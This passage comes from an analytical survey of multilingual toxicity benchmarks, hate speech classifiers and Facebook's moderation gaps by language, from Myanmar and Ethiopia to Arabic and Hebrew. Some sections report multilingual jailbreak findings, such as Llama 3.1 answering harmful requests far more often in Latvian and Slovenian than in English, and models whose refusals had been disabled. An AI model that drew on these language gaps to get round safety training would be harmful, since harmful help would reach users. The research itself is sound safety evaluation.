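2. Pick some texts at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier is least certain.
3. Have people label them, add them to the training data and train a new classifier.

With this method, 3.09% of the texts sent for labelling were hateful, about 18 times the rate with random sampling. The team added public datasets and text written by GPT-3 for categories that remained rare.

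Some of the training examples came from Röttger and colleagues' hand-written English tests. These led the classifier to treat the phrase "all immigrants" itself as hate, because 17 of the 21 training examples containing it were hateful. OpenAI's team corrected such faults by adding more artificial examples, such as insults to a group paired with the same insults to an object.

Only about 5% of the training examples were in languages other than English. Markov and colleagues said this was because nearly all of OpenAI's traffic was in English, and that they had "not yet rigorously evaluated or optimized performance on non-English text". Citing Aluru and colleagues' transfer experiments, they expected that a multilingual version would need more data and perhaps a different way of splitting text into units.

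This is unusually direct evidence of what a leading developer knew 14 months before the jailbreak papers. OpenAI had said publicly that one of its safety measures had almost no training outside English. But the statement concerns a filter separate from the language model, so it does not show whether a model's own refusals would work in Zulu or Bengali.

### Where the two services stand in 2026

Perspective API stopped taking requests for new access after February 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to a replacement. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because there is now less demand for a standalone tool of this kind. Once the service stops, nobody will be able to rerun experiments that depended on it, so Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets.

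OpenAI's moderation service is still running, is free, and scores text in thirteen categories. Its default name, "omni-moderation-latest", refers to OpenAI's current model, so the same text can get a different score next year. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, covers seven languages and was trained on Jigsaw's competition data. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier both has a clear definition of what it measures and allows researchers to repeat a measurement later.

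### Using Perspective to score what models write

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) used Perspective, a tool for filtering people's comments, to measure the toxicity of text written by language models. They took 100,000 sentences from English web pages, with equal numbers from four bands of toxicity, and cut each in half. A model received the first half as a prompt and wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) each. Perspective then scored every continuation.

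Write t(c<sub>i</sub>) for the toxicity score of the i-th continuation. The first measure, expected maximum toxicity, takes the worst of the 25 continuations for each prompt p and averages over the whole set of prompts P:

EMT = (1/|P|) Σ<sub>p</sub> max<sub>i</sub> t(c<sub>i</sub>)

The second is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 scored 0.5 or more.

| Model | At least one toxic continuation, harmless prompts | At least one toxic continuation, toxic prompts |
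|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 60% | 90% |
| GPT-2 | 48% | 88% |
| GPT-3 | 50% | 87% |
| CTRL, web setting | 50% | 85% |
| CTRL, Wikipedia setting | 44% | 82% |

The 50% for GPT-3 is the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25, so the risk for a single continuation can be much lower. If every continuation carried the same independent risk, that risk would be about 2.7%, which would still be a serious problem for a product that writes millions of sentences.

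Gehman and colleagues then tried to make GPT-2 produce less toxic text. Blocking a list of swear words and slurs lowered the share for harmless prompts only from 48% to 43%. Further pretraining on text that Perspective had rated as harmless lowered it to 23%. They traced the problem to the pretraining data, which contained a lot of abuse.

These results all depend on Perspective's accuracy. The researchers' own judgements matched its labels for 88% of a sample of 100 web documents, but for only 80% of 100 texts written by GPT-2. They also read its score as the probability that a text is toxic. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw had adjusted the scores on data that was half toxic and half harmless. This is a strong objection because, if 1% of texts are toxic, a score of 0.9 on such a scale means a text has only about an 8% probability of being toxic.

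The toxicity of a model's output can be measured only in languages that the scoring tool covers, and only as well as the tool covers them. In work from 2021 that Hartmann and colleagues cite, Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. A model that often used the Hindi word would therefore have seemed non-toxic. Perspective had no Hindi model until December of that year, which may fully explain the low score, but it still returned one. It also rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages, so a model may seem more toxic in German than it is.

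Perspective also changed over time. When other researchers rescored the *RealToxicityPrompts* prompts with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to harmless and only 232 changed the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. A team that compared its new model with results published in an earlier year could have seen an improvement that came entirely from Jigsaw's retraining of Perspective.

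Some developers also used Perspective to filter pretraining text and then to score the resulting model's output for toxicity. If the filter wrongly removes text by gay writers or text in African American English, the model learns less about how these groups write. The toxicity scores will not reveal this loss because they come from the same tool that filtered the text.

### Abuse that nobody requested

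*RealToxicityPrompts* measures what a model writes when it continues a text. *GLaM* (2021), a Google paper that used the same prompts, defines the failure as "unintentionally toxic" text. No user has asked for anything harmful, and the models tested in 2020 had no safety training that could fail. In a jailbreak study, by contrast, researchers ask for something harmful and check whether the model helps.

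A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Perspective would give a low score to calm instructions for poisoning a water supply, because they contain no rude words. A model that declines every such request might still swear when it continues a forum argument. The two measures are harder to separate for toxic prompts, because a prompt containing half an insult works like a request to finish it. Even then, the test measures how abusive the continuation is and has no separate category for refusals.

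Researchers who extended this work to other languages before October 2023 studied only the first kind of failure. In *Probing Toxic Content in Large Pre-Trained Language Models*, Ousidhoum, Zhao and colleagues (2021) examined models for English, French and Arabic. They wrote cause-and-effect sentences about social groups and left out the last word. One might read "The [group] moved away because they are …". The model fills in the missing word, and logistic regression classifiers help estimate how much potentially harmful content the models associate with each group.

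This was early evidence that models produced toxic completions in languages other than English, and it covered Arabic before Perspective did. It is weaker evidence about which language has the highest rate of them, because the models for the three languages were trained on different text, and a template that sounds natural in English may be awkward in Arabic. Either could cause a difference in rates.

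### Insults added by machine translation

Meta's translation researchers measured toxicity in far more languages. For *No Language Left Behind* (2022), a project to translate between 200 languages, they compiled a list of toxic words in each one. They used the lists to look for added toxicity, meaning toxic words in a translation that have no counterpart in the original. For example, a user translating a harmless sentence might get an insult they didn't ask for.

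*Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues, October 2022) used the lists to check translations of 472,991 English sentences that mention many kinds of people, such as "I am a disabled parent." None of the English sentences contained a listed word. Meta's model translated them into 164 languages, and the researchers counted a translation as toxic if it contained a listed word.

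The rate ranged from 0% to 5% and was below 1% for all but 13 languages. Native speakers checked every flagged translation in several languages. The last column shows the number they confirmed divided by the number of sentences translated.

| Language | Flagged | Confirmed | Confirmed share of all translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda | 5,264 | 4,951 | 1.05% |
| Basque | 4,802 | 4,757 | 1.01% |
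| Spanish | 1,827 | 1,827 | 0.39% |
| French | 898 | 897 | 0.19% |
| Western Persian | 1,192 | 765 | 0.16% |
| Catalan | 158 | 158 | 0.03% |
| Chinese (simplified) | 49 | 20 | under 0.01% |

Some errors were mistranslations, such as a Catalan translation that called a "gangly" child a bastard. In others, the model produced an offensive word that matched nothing in the English. The model added toxic words to 1.5% of its translations of sentences about sexual orientation, compared with 0.4% for sentences about disability and other differences in ability.

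Costa-jussà and colleagues report that the languages with the most added toxicity tend to be low-resource, which they define as having no more than a million publicly available sentence pairs. Of the six languages with rates above 2%, Luo, Yoruba, Southwestern Dinka and Tok Pisin are low-resource by this definition, but Indonesian and Tswana are not. Added toxicity had no detectable relation to the quality of translation into a language (a correlation of −0.06). Part of the variation may come from the word lists, since a list with many ambiguous words will flag more sentences.

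The lists also failed for some of the languages of most interest. The researchers left out 36 of the 200 languages. These included Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Burmese and Thai, in which their software could not reliably separate words, and Igbo, for which the list was too inaccurate. A speech translation system described in *SeamlessM4T* (2023) later added toxic words to 0.19% of text translations of the same sentences, averaged over its languages, but the results are not directly comparable because the input was spoken and the set of languages was different.

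A year before the jailbreak papers, Meta measured one kind of harmful output from a text-generating model in 164 languages and found it generally more common in languages with less data. Of all the work on toxic output, this study comes closest to the later finding in the range of languages it covers. The failure was a translation error, however, unrelated to whether a model declines a request.

### PolygloToxicityPrompts and RTP-LX

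The multilingual versions of *RealToxicityPrompts* came only after the jailbreak papers. Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024) searched more than 100 million web documents for toxic and harmless text to build *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, a set of 425,000 prompts, with 25,000 in each of 17 languages. They found almost no toxic text in nine of the languages because the makers of the web collection had already deleted pages containing words on a blocklist. They filled the gap with toxic text translated from other languages, which makes up about a sixth of the prompts.

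They tested 62 models on a smaller set of 5,000 prompts per language. The table gives results for three multilingual models and groups languages by Joshi and colleagues' classes. The average is over ten continuations per prompt.

| Model | Average toxicity: class 5 | Class 4 | Class 3 | Prompts with a toxic continuation: class 5 | Class 4 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.197 | 0.207 | 0.216 | 26% | 29% | 27% |
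| Aya 101 | 0.179 | 0.203 | 0.212 | 34% | 35% | 39% |
| BLOOMZ 7B | 0.182 | 0.169 | 0.222 | 34% | 29% | 42% |

Jain and colleagues conclude that toxicity rises as language resources fall, but the averages for GPT-3.5 and Aya rise by only 0.02 to 0.03, and the share of prompts that led GPT-3.5 to produce toxic text shows no steady trend. Differences this small could easily come from Perspective, which scored every continuation and does not score all languages consistently. If Perspective still processed only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit other researchers had found, it also missed much of the typical prompt, which was about 400 tokens long.

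The test does not cover languages with very little data. "Low-resource" here means class 3, which includes Indonesian, and the team explains that it could not test lower classes because no toxicity detectors exist for those languages. All the models were highly toxic in Hindi and Czech. For Hindi, the researchers suspect that the cause is a shortage of both pretraining text and safety training. They cite the 2023 jailbreak work in support, so by 2024 research on multilingual toxicity had begun to draw on jailbreak research.

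Further training of any kind after pretraining made a larger difference than language. Models with only pretraining averaged 0.281, while those also trained to follow instructions or match people's preferences scored clearly lower. A chat version of Llama 2 had the lowest average, 0.078. This kind of training evidently reduces unrequested abuse as well as compliance with requests for abuse.

For RTP-LX, by de Wynter and colleagues (2024), people translated prompts from the original English set and adapted them to each culture. This costs more than collecting web text but gives prompts that match across languages. In a comparison by Jain and colleagues, RTP-LX prompts drew less toxicity from models than the team's own prompts did, probably because the RTP-LX prompts are shorter. *FrenchToxicityPrompts* used 50,000 prompts from French web text to test 14 models.

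*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) examines the second kind of failure. It uses both multilingual sets as supporting tests, but its main test measures how often a model gives harmful answers to 1,400 harmful requests in each of 12 European languages. The table shows some of the results for two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 with its ordinary safety training.

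| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6% | 3.3% |
| German | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Polish | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Slovak | 12.2% | 2.4% |
| Slovenian | 33.7% | 7.4% |
| Latvian | 34.6% | 5.6% |

The smaller model answered harmfully more than fifty times as often in Latvian as in English. The gap was far narrower in the larger model, where Slovak speakers got slightly fewer harmful answers than English speakers. Two safety classifiers rated the answers, and GPT-4o mini decided the cases where they disagreed, so the figures depend on how accurately the classifiers assess Latvian.

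Krasnodębska and colleagues also took versions of both models whose refusals other developers had disabled, and trained them to refuse again. After training only on English examples, the larger model gave harmful answers to 9.1% of requests in the six languages the researchers call low-resource. Training on all 12 languages lowered this to 0.8%, but it used twelve times as many examples, so the improvement may be due as much to the number of examples as to the added languages. The smaller model did worse after training on all 12 languages, giving harmful answers to 6.0% of these requests, compared with 3.3% after English-only training.

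## Company documents and investigations of platform moderation by language

Jigsaw and OpenAI published technical papers about their filters. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, has released far less about how its classifiers perform in each language. Most of what outsiders know comes from UN investigators, reviews the company paid for, and journalists who interviewed former staff or obtained internal documents. These sources are good evidence of what the company knew and which languages it chose to cover, but they contain few error rates, and the most striking one is hard to interpret.

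### Myanmar

By early 2018, about 700,000 Rohingya, members of a Muslim minority, had fled a military crackdown in Myanmar. That March, Marzuki Darusman, who chaired the UN's fact-finding mission on the country, told reporters that social media had played a "determining role" in Myanmar and that social media there meant Facebook, according to Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018). The mission's August report, as quoted by Euronews (2018), was more measured. It called the role of social media "significant" and Facebook's response "slow and ineffective", although improved in recent months. The Intercept (2018) reported that Facebook had brushed off the investigators themselves five times over calls for the murder of a human rights worker.

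Facebook replied on the day the report came out. It admitted it had been "too slow to act" and said it now had better technology for identifying hate speech, according to Opinio Juris' *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (2018).

Reuters' investigation *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018), published the same month, explains much of the delay. Its reporters interviewed former reviewers and read messages that Facebook employees had sent to activists in a private group. The table combines Reuters' figures with Facebook's.

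| Date | Burmese-speaking reviewers | Active users in Myanmar | Where the reviewer figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1 | – | Employees' messages |
| Early 2015 | 2 | – | Employees' messages |
| During 2015 | About 4 | 7.3 million | Reuters investigation |
| June 2018 | Over 60 | 18 million | Company statement |
| November 2018 | 99 | – | Company statement |

Before 2015, most of the people who reviewed Burmese posts for Facebook spoke English. A former worker at the outsourced review centre in Manila recalled that the team would report that it didn't know the language and leave the case to Facebook. In 2015 there was one reviewer for roughly every 1.8 million users, and in June 2018 there was one for every 300,000.

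Software could not make up for the shortage of reviewers. Most people in Myanmar typed in Zawgyi, an encoding of Burmese letters that differs from Unicode, the international standard. The same word can therefore reach a classifier as two different sequences of codes, as happens when Hindi is typed in two scripts. Facebook's Warofka (2018), in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, acknowledged that this made both automatic detection and user reporting harder.

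The Reuters reporters also tried Facebook's translation tool on a Burmese post that used a slur for Muslims and urged people to kill every one they saw. The tool translated the post as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar." Facebook replied that it used a different system to detect hate speech, so the mistranslation is only indirect evidence about its classifiers. But a company official conceded that the detection systems had trouble with Burmese script.

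In Myanmar, Facebook depended on users to report hate, although its reporting menus were in English for years. In April 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the company's systems had detected inflammatory messages in September 2017. Six Myanmar organisations replied, "We believe your system, in this case, was us", and Zuckerberg apologised.

Facebook also commissioned the *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) from BSR, a non-profit consultancy that advises companies on human rights. BSR consulted about 60 people affected by or familiar with Facebook's role in Myanmar. Some of them doubted that software could learn Burmese from so little data. Facebook answered that it used software mainly to find posts for people to review. BSR had editorial control, but it did not audit the company or judge how well its procedures worked.

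In response, Warofka accepted that before 2018 "we weren't doing enough" and published some figures. Facebook had acted on about 64,000 pieces of hate speech in Myanmar in the third quarter of 2018, and had found 63% of them before any user reported them, up from 13% at the end of 2017. Facebook was therefore relying less on user reports, but the percentage, like Meta's later worldwide figures, leaves out hate speech that stayed online. In August, Reuters had found more than 1,000 posts, comments and images attacking Rohingya or other Muslims, some up to six years old. That collection proves that a lot of hate speech remained, but it doesn't give a rate either.

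Neither inquiry measured how much of the violence Facebook caused. BSR distinguishes between causing a harm, contributing to it and being linked to it through a product, and it placed Facebook's role in spreading hate speech in the last category. It warned that overestimating this role could draw attention away from the government and the military. Facebook paid for the review, so this judgement deserves some caution, but a stronger claim about Facebook's role would need evidence about who saw which posts and what they did afterwards.

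The evidence that Facebook knew of the problem is much firmer. Researchers and activists had warned the company repeatedly since at least 2013, in emails, calls and talks at its headquarters. Mia Garlick, its policy director for the region, told Reuters that the company had been "too slow to respond" to these warnings.

### Four of India's 22 official languages

In November 2019, Facebook announced that of the hate speech it removed, its software found 80% before any user reported it. TIME's *Facebook Says It’s Removing More Hate Speech Than Ever Before* examined which languages this covered. The company said it had working hate speech classifiers in more than 40 languages, including four of India's 22 official ones: Hindi, Bengali, Urdu and Tamil. TIME calculated from census data that about a quarter of Indians spoke neither English nor any of these four.

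Facebook had no classifier for Assamese, which has 23.6 million speakers, while Assamese posts were calling Bengali-speaking Muslims "parasites" and "rats". The company said it had too few examples to train one. Users had reported few hateful Assamese posts that could serve as examples, and without a classifier Facebook still relied on those reports. It employed Assamese-speaking reviewers but would not say how many, and they mostly looked at posts that users had reported.

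Facebook had overcome a shortage of labelled posts in Burmese. TIME reports that after the violence against the Rohingya, the company paid 100 Burmese speakers to review posts and used their decisions to train a Burmese classifier. Such shortages therefore resulted partly from how Facebook spent its money. Two Facebook officials also gave TIME a reasonable argument for delay, saying that the company was holding back several new classifiers until they were more accurate, so that they would not take down harmless posts.

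### The Facebook Papers and the Bengali discrepancy

Frances Haugen, a product manager who left Facebook in May 2021, gave thousands of pages of internal documents to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Her lawyers provided redacted copies to Congress, and a group of 17 American news organisations reported on them that October. Many of the documents are conversations among employees on the company's internal message board, according to New America's *Meta's Missteps*. They show what staff believed and told one another, but one employee's remark is not necessarily the company's considered finding. The public learned of most of the documents through passages that journalists selected.

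One of the documents is a presentation on anti-Muslim hate speech in India. Iyengar's CNN article *Facebook has language blind spots around the world that allow hate speech* quotes its explanation that much of this content was "never flagged or actioned" because of "our lack of Hindi and Bengali classifiers". A Reuters report carried by TechCentral describes the presentation as undated, but a person familiar with the disclosures placed it in 2021. Facebook replied that it already had hate speech classifiers in both languages by then, though the dates it gave do not match what it had told TIME.

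| Statement | Hindi | Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook to TIME, November 2019 | Hate speech classifier in use | Hate speech classifier in use |
| Staff presentation, probably 2021 | No classifier | No classifier |
| Facebook to Reuters, October 2021 | Hate speech classifier added in 2018; violence and incitement classifier in 2021 | Hate speech classifier added in 2020; violence and incitement classifier in 2021 |

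The first of the two conflicts, between the staff and the company, may have an innocent explanation. The presentation included calls to drive Muslims out of India, which the company might have treated as incitement. If the staff wrote it early in 2021, they could have meant the violence and incitement classifiers, which Facebook added that year. They may also have known of the hate speech classifiers but thought them too weak to count.

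The second conflict is between Facebook's own statements. The company described a Bengali classifier as working in November 2019, but also said it added one in 2020. It may have counted a trial version in 2019, or replaced an early classifier in 2020 and given the date of the replacement. One of the statements may also be wrong. Facebook does not appear to have explained the difference, so the safest conclusion is that Bengali coverage was at best very new in late 2019.

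Facebook refused to tell TIME how well its classifiers worked in individual languages, so the fact that it listed a language as covered told outsiders little, and they could not check what that coverage meant in practice.

### Ethiopia and Afghanistan

In 2020, Facebook had no hate speech classifier for Amharic or Oromo, two of the most widely spoken languages in Ethiopia, according to an internal document described by TechCentral. Late that year, war broke out between the Ethiopian government and rebels from the Tigray region. Facebook was already reviewing every six months which countries were most at risk of violence, and in 2021 it put Ethiopia in the top group of ten. WIRED's *Facebook Is Everywhere; Its Moderation Is Nowhere Close* reports that in December 2020 the company lacked staff with the right local and language expertise for four of those ten countries.

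Iyengar describes a later document that lists Amharic and Oromo among more than a dozen languages that Facebook prioritized in the first half of 2021, partly because of the "risk of offline violence". By October, Facebook said it could detect hate speech in both, so it seems to have built these classifiers after the fighting had started. Haugen told reporters that the company usually added a language "under crisis conditions".

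Facebook also said it had hired reviewers in Amharic, Oromo, Tigrinya and Somali. That same month, Reuters reporters still found Amharic posts with death threats against ethnic groups. Ethiopian researchers told VICE that volunteers were sending the company spreadsheets of dangerous posts and often had to explain the context to its staff. These accounts show that abuse got through after the company announced its improvements, but not how much or whether it made the war worse.

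In Afghanistan, users could not easily report hate speech. Facebook staff wrote in a January 2021 research note that the company had translated only a few of its hate speech reporting categories into Pashto, and that even the Pashto term for "hate speech" seemed inaccurate. The company also lacked a list of local slurs in Pashto and Dari, the country's two main languages, according to an Associated Press report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021). As in Assamese, fewer usable reports meant fewer examples for a future classifier. In October 2021, Facebook said it had a hate speech classifier for Urdu but still none for Pashto.

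In other documents reported by WIRED, staff estimated in 2019 that training a hate speech classifier for a single market took 4,000 human reviews a day. When an employee asked whether that number would shrink as the systems improved, a colleague answered that it would not, because the systems "need teachers (human reviewers) to grow". Röttger and colleagues' experiments needed far fewer labels, probably because a platform has to keep up with new slurs and topics and find rare hateful posts in ordinary traffic.

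Facebook told Reuters that it decided where to use such systems based on market size and the risk in the country. Under that rule, Facebook could leave a language with few speakers without these systems until those speakers were in danger.

Facebook generally defended itself with worldwide figures. It said it had spent $13 billion on safety since 2016, had hate speech classifiers in more than 50 languages, and had, in nine months, halved the amount of hate speech that users saw. These figures don't show how well it moderated Pashto or Amharic, because a worldwide average can improve while moderation in one language gets worse. According to TechCentral, Facebook declined to say how many countries had no working hate speech classifier.

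### Arabic and the 77% figure

Arabic was the third most common language on Facebook, and the company had both reviewers and classifiers for it. The main complaint was that they removed too much. "We were incorrectly enforcing counterterrorism content in Arabic," employees wrote in one of the leaked documents. News reports cited three error rates from these files but disagreed about what each one measured.

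| Figure | The Philadelphia Inquirer | WIRED |
|---|---|---|
| 77% | Human reviewers flagged inoffensive posts as terrorist content | Algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly flagged posts |
| 90% | Reviewers wrongly flagged a set of posts in Egyptian dialect | Reviewers wrongly acted on a set of posts by one Egyptian journalist |
| Nearly half | Share of appealed Arabic removals that were mistakes | Share of appealed closures of advertisers' accounts that were mistakes |

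The 77% comes from a December 2020 document about moderation in the Middle East and North Africa. It probably means that 77% of the posts flagged as terrorist content were harmless, which would be a precision of 0.23. The first account could also mean that Facebook flagged 77% of all inoffensive Arabic posts, but that is hardly possible, because it would have flagged most of what Arabic speakers wrote. Neither report states that Facebook removed every post it flagged, and they disagree about whether people or software made the mistakes.

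WIRED's description of this as worse than a coin flip is misleading. A coin flip would flag half of all posts, and if 1% of posts were terrorist content, its precision would be 0.01. Classifiers that search for rare content often have low precision, as the tests on random tweets showed. Without the same figure for English, the 77% does not show that Facebook treated Arabic worse. Facebook said the number was wrong and that it had seen no evidence of such poor performance.

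The other two rates come from narrow samples. The 90% rate is for posts by Hosam El Sokkari, a former head of the BBC's Arabic service, whom Facebook had blocked from livestreaming over a post that criticised a conservative cleric. It is weak evidence about Egyptian Arabic in general. Facebook restored his posts and said it was considering hiring reviewers with a wider range of dialects. The rate of nearly half covers only decisions that people appealed, and people are more likely to appeal when they think they are right.

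The documents are more useful for explaining the errors. Most Arabic review was done in Casablanca, where the contractor hired locally, and Moroccan speakers often struggle with the dialects of Iraq or the Gulf. The Casablanca office had claimed in a company survey that it could handle every dialect. "This cannot be the case, though we understand the pressure to make that claim," an employee wrote, in a passage quoted by Iyengar. Reviewers' knowledge of Iraqi dialect was "close to non-existent", although Iraq had the most reported hate speech in the region.

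Staff wanted separate classifiers for Arabic dialects, but a lead engineer considered this impossible because the company had barely enough labelled posts to maintain one for the language as a whole.

Facebook also missed a great deal of harmful content in Arabic. ISD, a research organisation that helped the news outlet POLITICO examine the papers, concluded that the company was failing to detect violent hate speech and terrorist content. A reviewer or classifier that handles a dialect poorly can make both kinds of error, mistaking a news report for praise of a militant group and overlooking a threat written in local slang.

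### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

Fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021 led to the only one of these inquiries that compared two languages directly. Facebook's Oversight Board, a group of outside experts funded by the company, called for an independent review of whether Facebook moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias. The company again hired BSR, which interviewed staff and users, examined individual cases and internal data, and published its conclusions in September 2022.

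| | Arabic | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts wrongly removed | More per user | Fewer per user, but it happened |
| Violating posts missed | It happened | More |
| Posts that software flagged before users did | Much higher rate | Much lower rate |
| Classifier for hostile speech | Yes | No |
| Reviewers | Posts possibly sent to people who did not know the dialect | Staff lost in the weeks before the fighting |

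Arabic, which had a classifier, had more over-flagging, and the language without one had more under-flagging. A list of missing classifiers, like the one TIME compiled for India, can therefore show where hate speech may be missed, as in Assamese, but not where a classifier takes down too many posts.

BSR also said that Facebook trained its Arabic classifiers on the decisions of reviewers, some of whom probably misunderstood Palestinian Arabic, so the classifiers likely learned the same mistakes. Hebrew reviewers nearly always understood both the language and the local context.

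Language was only part of the explanation. US law restricts support for organisations that the government lists as terrorist, and Facebook based its own rules partly on those lists, which contain mostly groups that identify as Muslim. Hamas governed Gaza, so ordinary political talk there was more likely to mention a banned organisation, and breaking the rules on such organisations carried especially heavy penalties. The policy would therefore have affected Palestinians more than Israelis even if Facebook's Arabic classifier had made no errors.

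In May 2021, Instagram hid posts with the hashtag #AlAqsa, which refers to the mosque in Jerusalem. Facebook said its algorithms had confused the mosque with a militant group, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. BSR instead found that a worker at an outside contractor had added the hashtag to a blocklist, drawing on a US Treasury list that included the Al-Aqsa Brigade.

BSR found no intentional bias against either side, but it found several cases of unintentional bias, in which neutral-looking rules and procedures affected Arabic speakers more. Its figures accounted for the different numbers of Arabic and Hebrew speakers, but not for possible differences in how often each group broke the rules, because Meta had no such data for individual countries. Meta also had no measure of the posts its moderation missed. BSR published no error rates and considered the internal data too unreliable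 to release in detail. The review is good evidence that the two systems differed and fairly good evidence of why, but it does not show how much they differed.

### What Meta changed

In its announcement, *Due Diligence on Israel and Palestine*, Meta emphasised the "good practice" that BSR had found, such as a special operations centre with Arabic and Hebrew speakers. In its formal reply, Meta (2022) agreed to carry out 10 of BSR's 21 recommendations fully and four in part, promised to study six, and rejected one. By then it had launched a Hebrew classifier and begun experimenting with software to recognise Arabic dialects. Meta added in a footnote that publishing the reply did not mean it accepted any of BSR's findings.

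Meta took two more years to introduce dialect recognition. In its final update, Meta (2025) reported that since November 2024 a new system had been sending Arabic posts to the reviewers most likely to understand their dialect. Meta expected the change to reduce errors but published no error rates from before or after it.

The update lists 16 of the 21 recommendations as fully implemented. Meta says it had completed four of these before September 2022 and had previously listed them under "no further action". Meta abandoned a plan to give users more specific reasons for penalties. It also dropped BSR's proposal to measure how much hate speech targets particular groups, such as Jews or Muslims, citing limited resources. BSR had proposed this after finding that Meta could not tell whether antisemitic posts had increased during the fighting.

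## Outside audits, staffing figures and interviews on moderation by language

Meta published almost nothing about its error rates in individual languages, so outsiders read the translated rules, checked which posts stayed online, compared the numbers of moderators that companies reported, and interviewed people who moderate posts or build classifiers. Most of this work appeared after October 2023, too late to warn anyone about multilingual jailbreaks, but it helps show how platforms treated different languages.

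### The rules in translation

People who cannot read a platform's rules will struggle to follow them or to report posts that break them. Internews, a non-profit that supports local media, and Localization Lab, a group that translates digital tools, compared Facebook's and YouTube's published rules in Amharic, Arabic, Bengali and Hindi with the English originals. For Internews' *Wait, Who's Timothy McVeigh?*, translators rated the rules on a Likert scale against criteria for quality and usability. They could not rate YouTube's Amharic rules because YouTube had already taken them down.

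| Kind of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong sense of a word | Facebook's Arabic ban on "calls" for violence referred to phone calls |
| Misleading associations | Arabic words for "lawful" suggested religious law |
| Offensive wording | In Facebook's Amharic rule on breastfeeding photos, "squeezing" became "crushing" |
| Regional or religious slant | Facebook's Bengali followed Indian usage and favoured terms that Hindus prefer over those of Muslims |
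| Missing text | Policy names, numbers and key terms disappeared, especially on YouTube |
| Unexplained American references | Facebook used Timothy McVeigh, the Oklahoma City bomber, as an example |

Facebook's Amharic translation of its rules was so poor that the reviewers had to read the English to understand it. The Arabic versions were mostly readable, as was YouTube's Hindi version. Facebook's interface worked in 112 languages but its rules were available in 76, while YouTube supported 71 languages and had translated its rules into 52. There was no Oromo or Tigrinya version, although Facebook considered Ethiopia one of the countries most at risk of violence.

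Anyone who reads both languages can check these mistranslations, so they are strong evidence that the companies gave some users bad instructions. They are weaker evidence about moderation, because the reviewers did not test whether ordinary users misunderstood the rules or whether moderators made more mistakes in these languages. Because the errors were regular, the reviewers suspected machine translation with little human checking, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

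### Test advertisements and translated posts

Global Witness, a campaign group, tested enforcement by submitting advertisements containing hate speech in several countries and recording whether the platform approved them. Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025), in *Think Outside the Data*, cite the group's 2022 work as evidence that technology companies repeatedly failed to deal with ethnic hate speech in Swahili. The tester knows what each advertisement contains, so every approval is a definite failure. But a handful of advertisements is too few to estimate a failure rate, and a company may review advertisements differently from ordinary posts. The method can reveal a gap between languages only if the tester also submits matching advertisements in English.

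A leaked Facebook document described staff running posts through Google Translate so that reviewers who read only English could judge them, a practice that could cause such failures. Lien and Vishwanath, in *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* (2025), took four borderline Mandarin phrases from the document, along with the English translations Facebook had used. One phrase meaning "you go die" had become "Monkey", and another meaning "devious woman" had become "thief". Lien and Vishwanath showed the Mandarin to people in Taiwan and the English to people in the United States, and asked both groups whether each phrase broke a platform's rules.

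The survey included five harmless sentences and excluded anyone who objected to two or more. That left 88 of the 100 people who answered in Mandarin and 175 of the 274 who answered in English. The two groups' answers differed significantly on three of the four phrases. "Monkey" and "thief" seemed less objectionable than the Mandarin originals. "Die loyal fans", a garbled version of an insult to a politician's or celebrity's followers, seemed worse. Machine translation could therefore lead to under-flagging some posts and over-flagging others.

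The experiment cannot separate the effect of bad translation from differences between the two groups, who lived in different countries and were recruited through different survey services. Lien and Vishwanath had accurate English translations of all four phrases but did not show them to anyone. Showing them to a third group, made up of Americans, would have revealed how much of the difference came from Google Translate. The experiment also cannot show how often Facebook's own staff made such mistakes, because it used only four phrases and the people judging them were members of the public, not trained reviewers.

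### What Twitter removed

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on enforcement by language. The researchers used the same day of tweets as *HateDay*, but enlarged the sample to 540,000 and labelled it according to Twitter's own hateful conduct policy. In February 2023, five months after the tweets were posted, they checked which were still online. The table covers random samples of 30,000 tweets per language.

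| Language | Hateful tweets found | Share removed | Suspended accounts, among those that posted hate | Suspended accounts, among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 58 | 26% | 12% | 11% |
| Indonesian | 37 | 24% | 17% | 5% |
| Turkish | 151 | 23% | 5% | 10% |
| Arabic | 76 | 22% | 12% | 27% |
| French | 181 | 20% | 9% | 4% |
| Spanish | 97 | 18% | 6% | 2% |
| German | 74 | 16% | 8% | 5% |
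| Portuguese | 32 | 9% | 3% | 3% |

About 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Users had deleted some of the other 20% themselves, so Twitter removed less than that. After accounting for other features of the tweets and their authors, Tonneau and colleagues found that Twitter was barely more likely to remove a hateful tweet than a harmless one. The German removal rate was no higher than the others, although Germany had a law requiring platforms to remove illegal hate speech.

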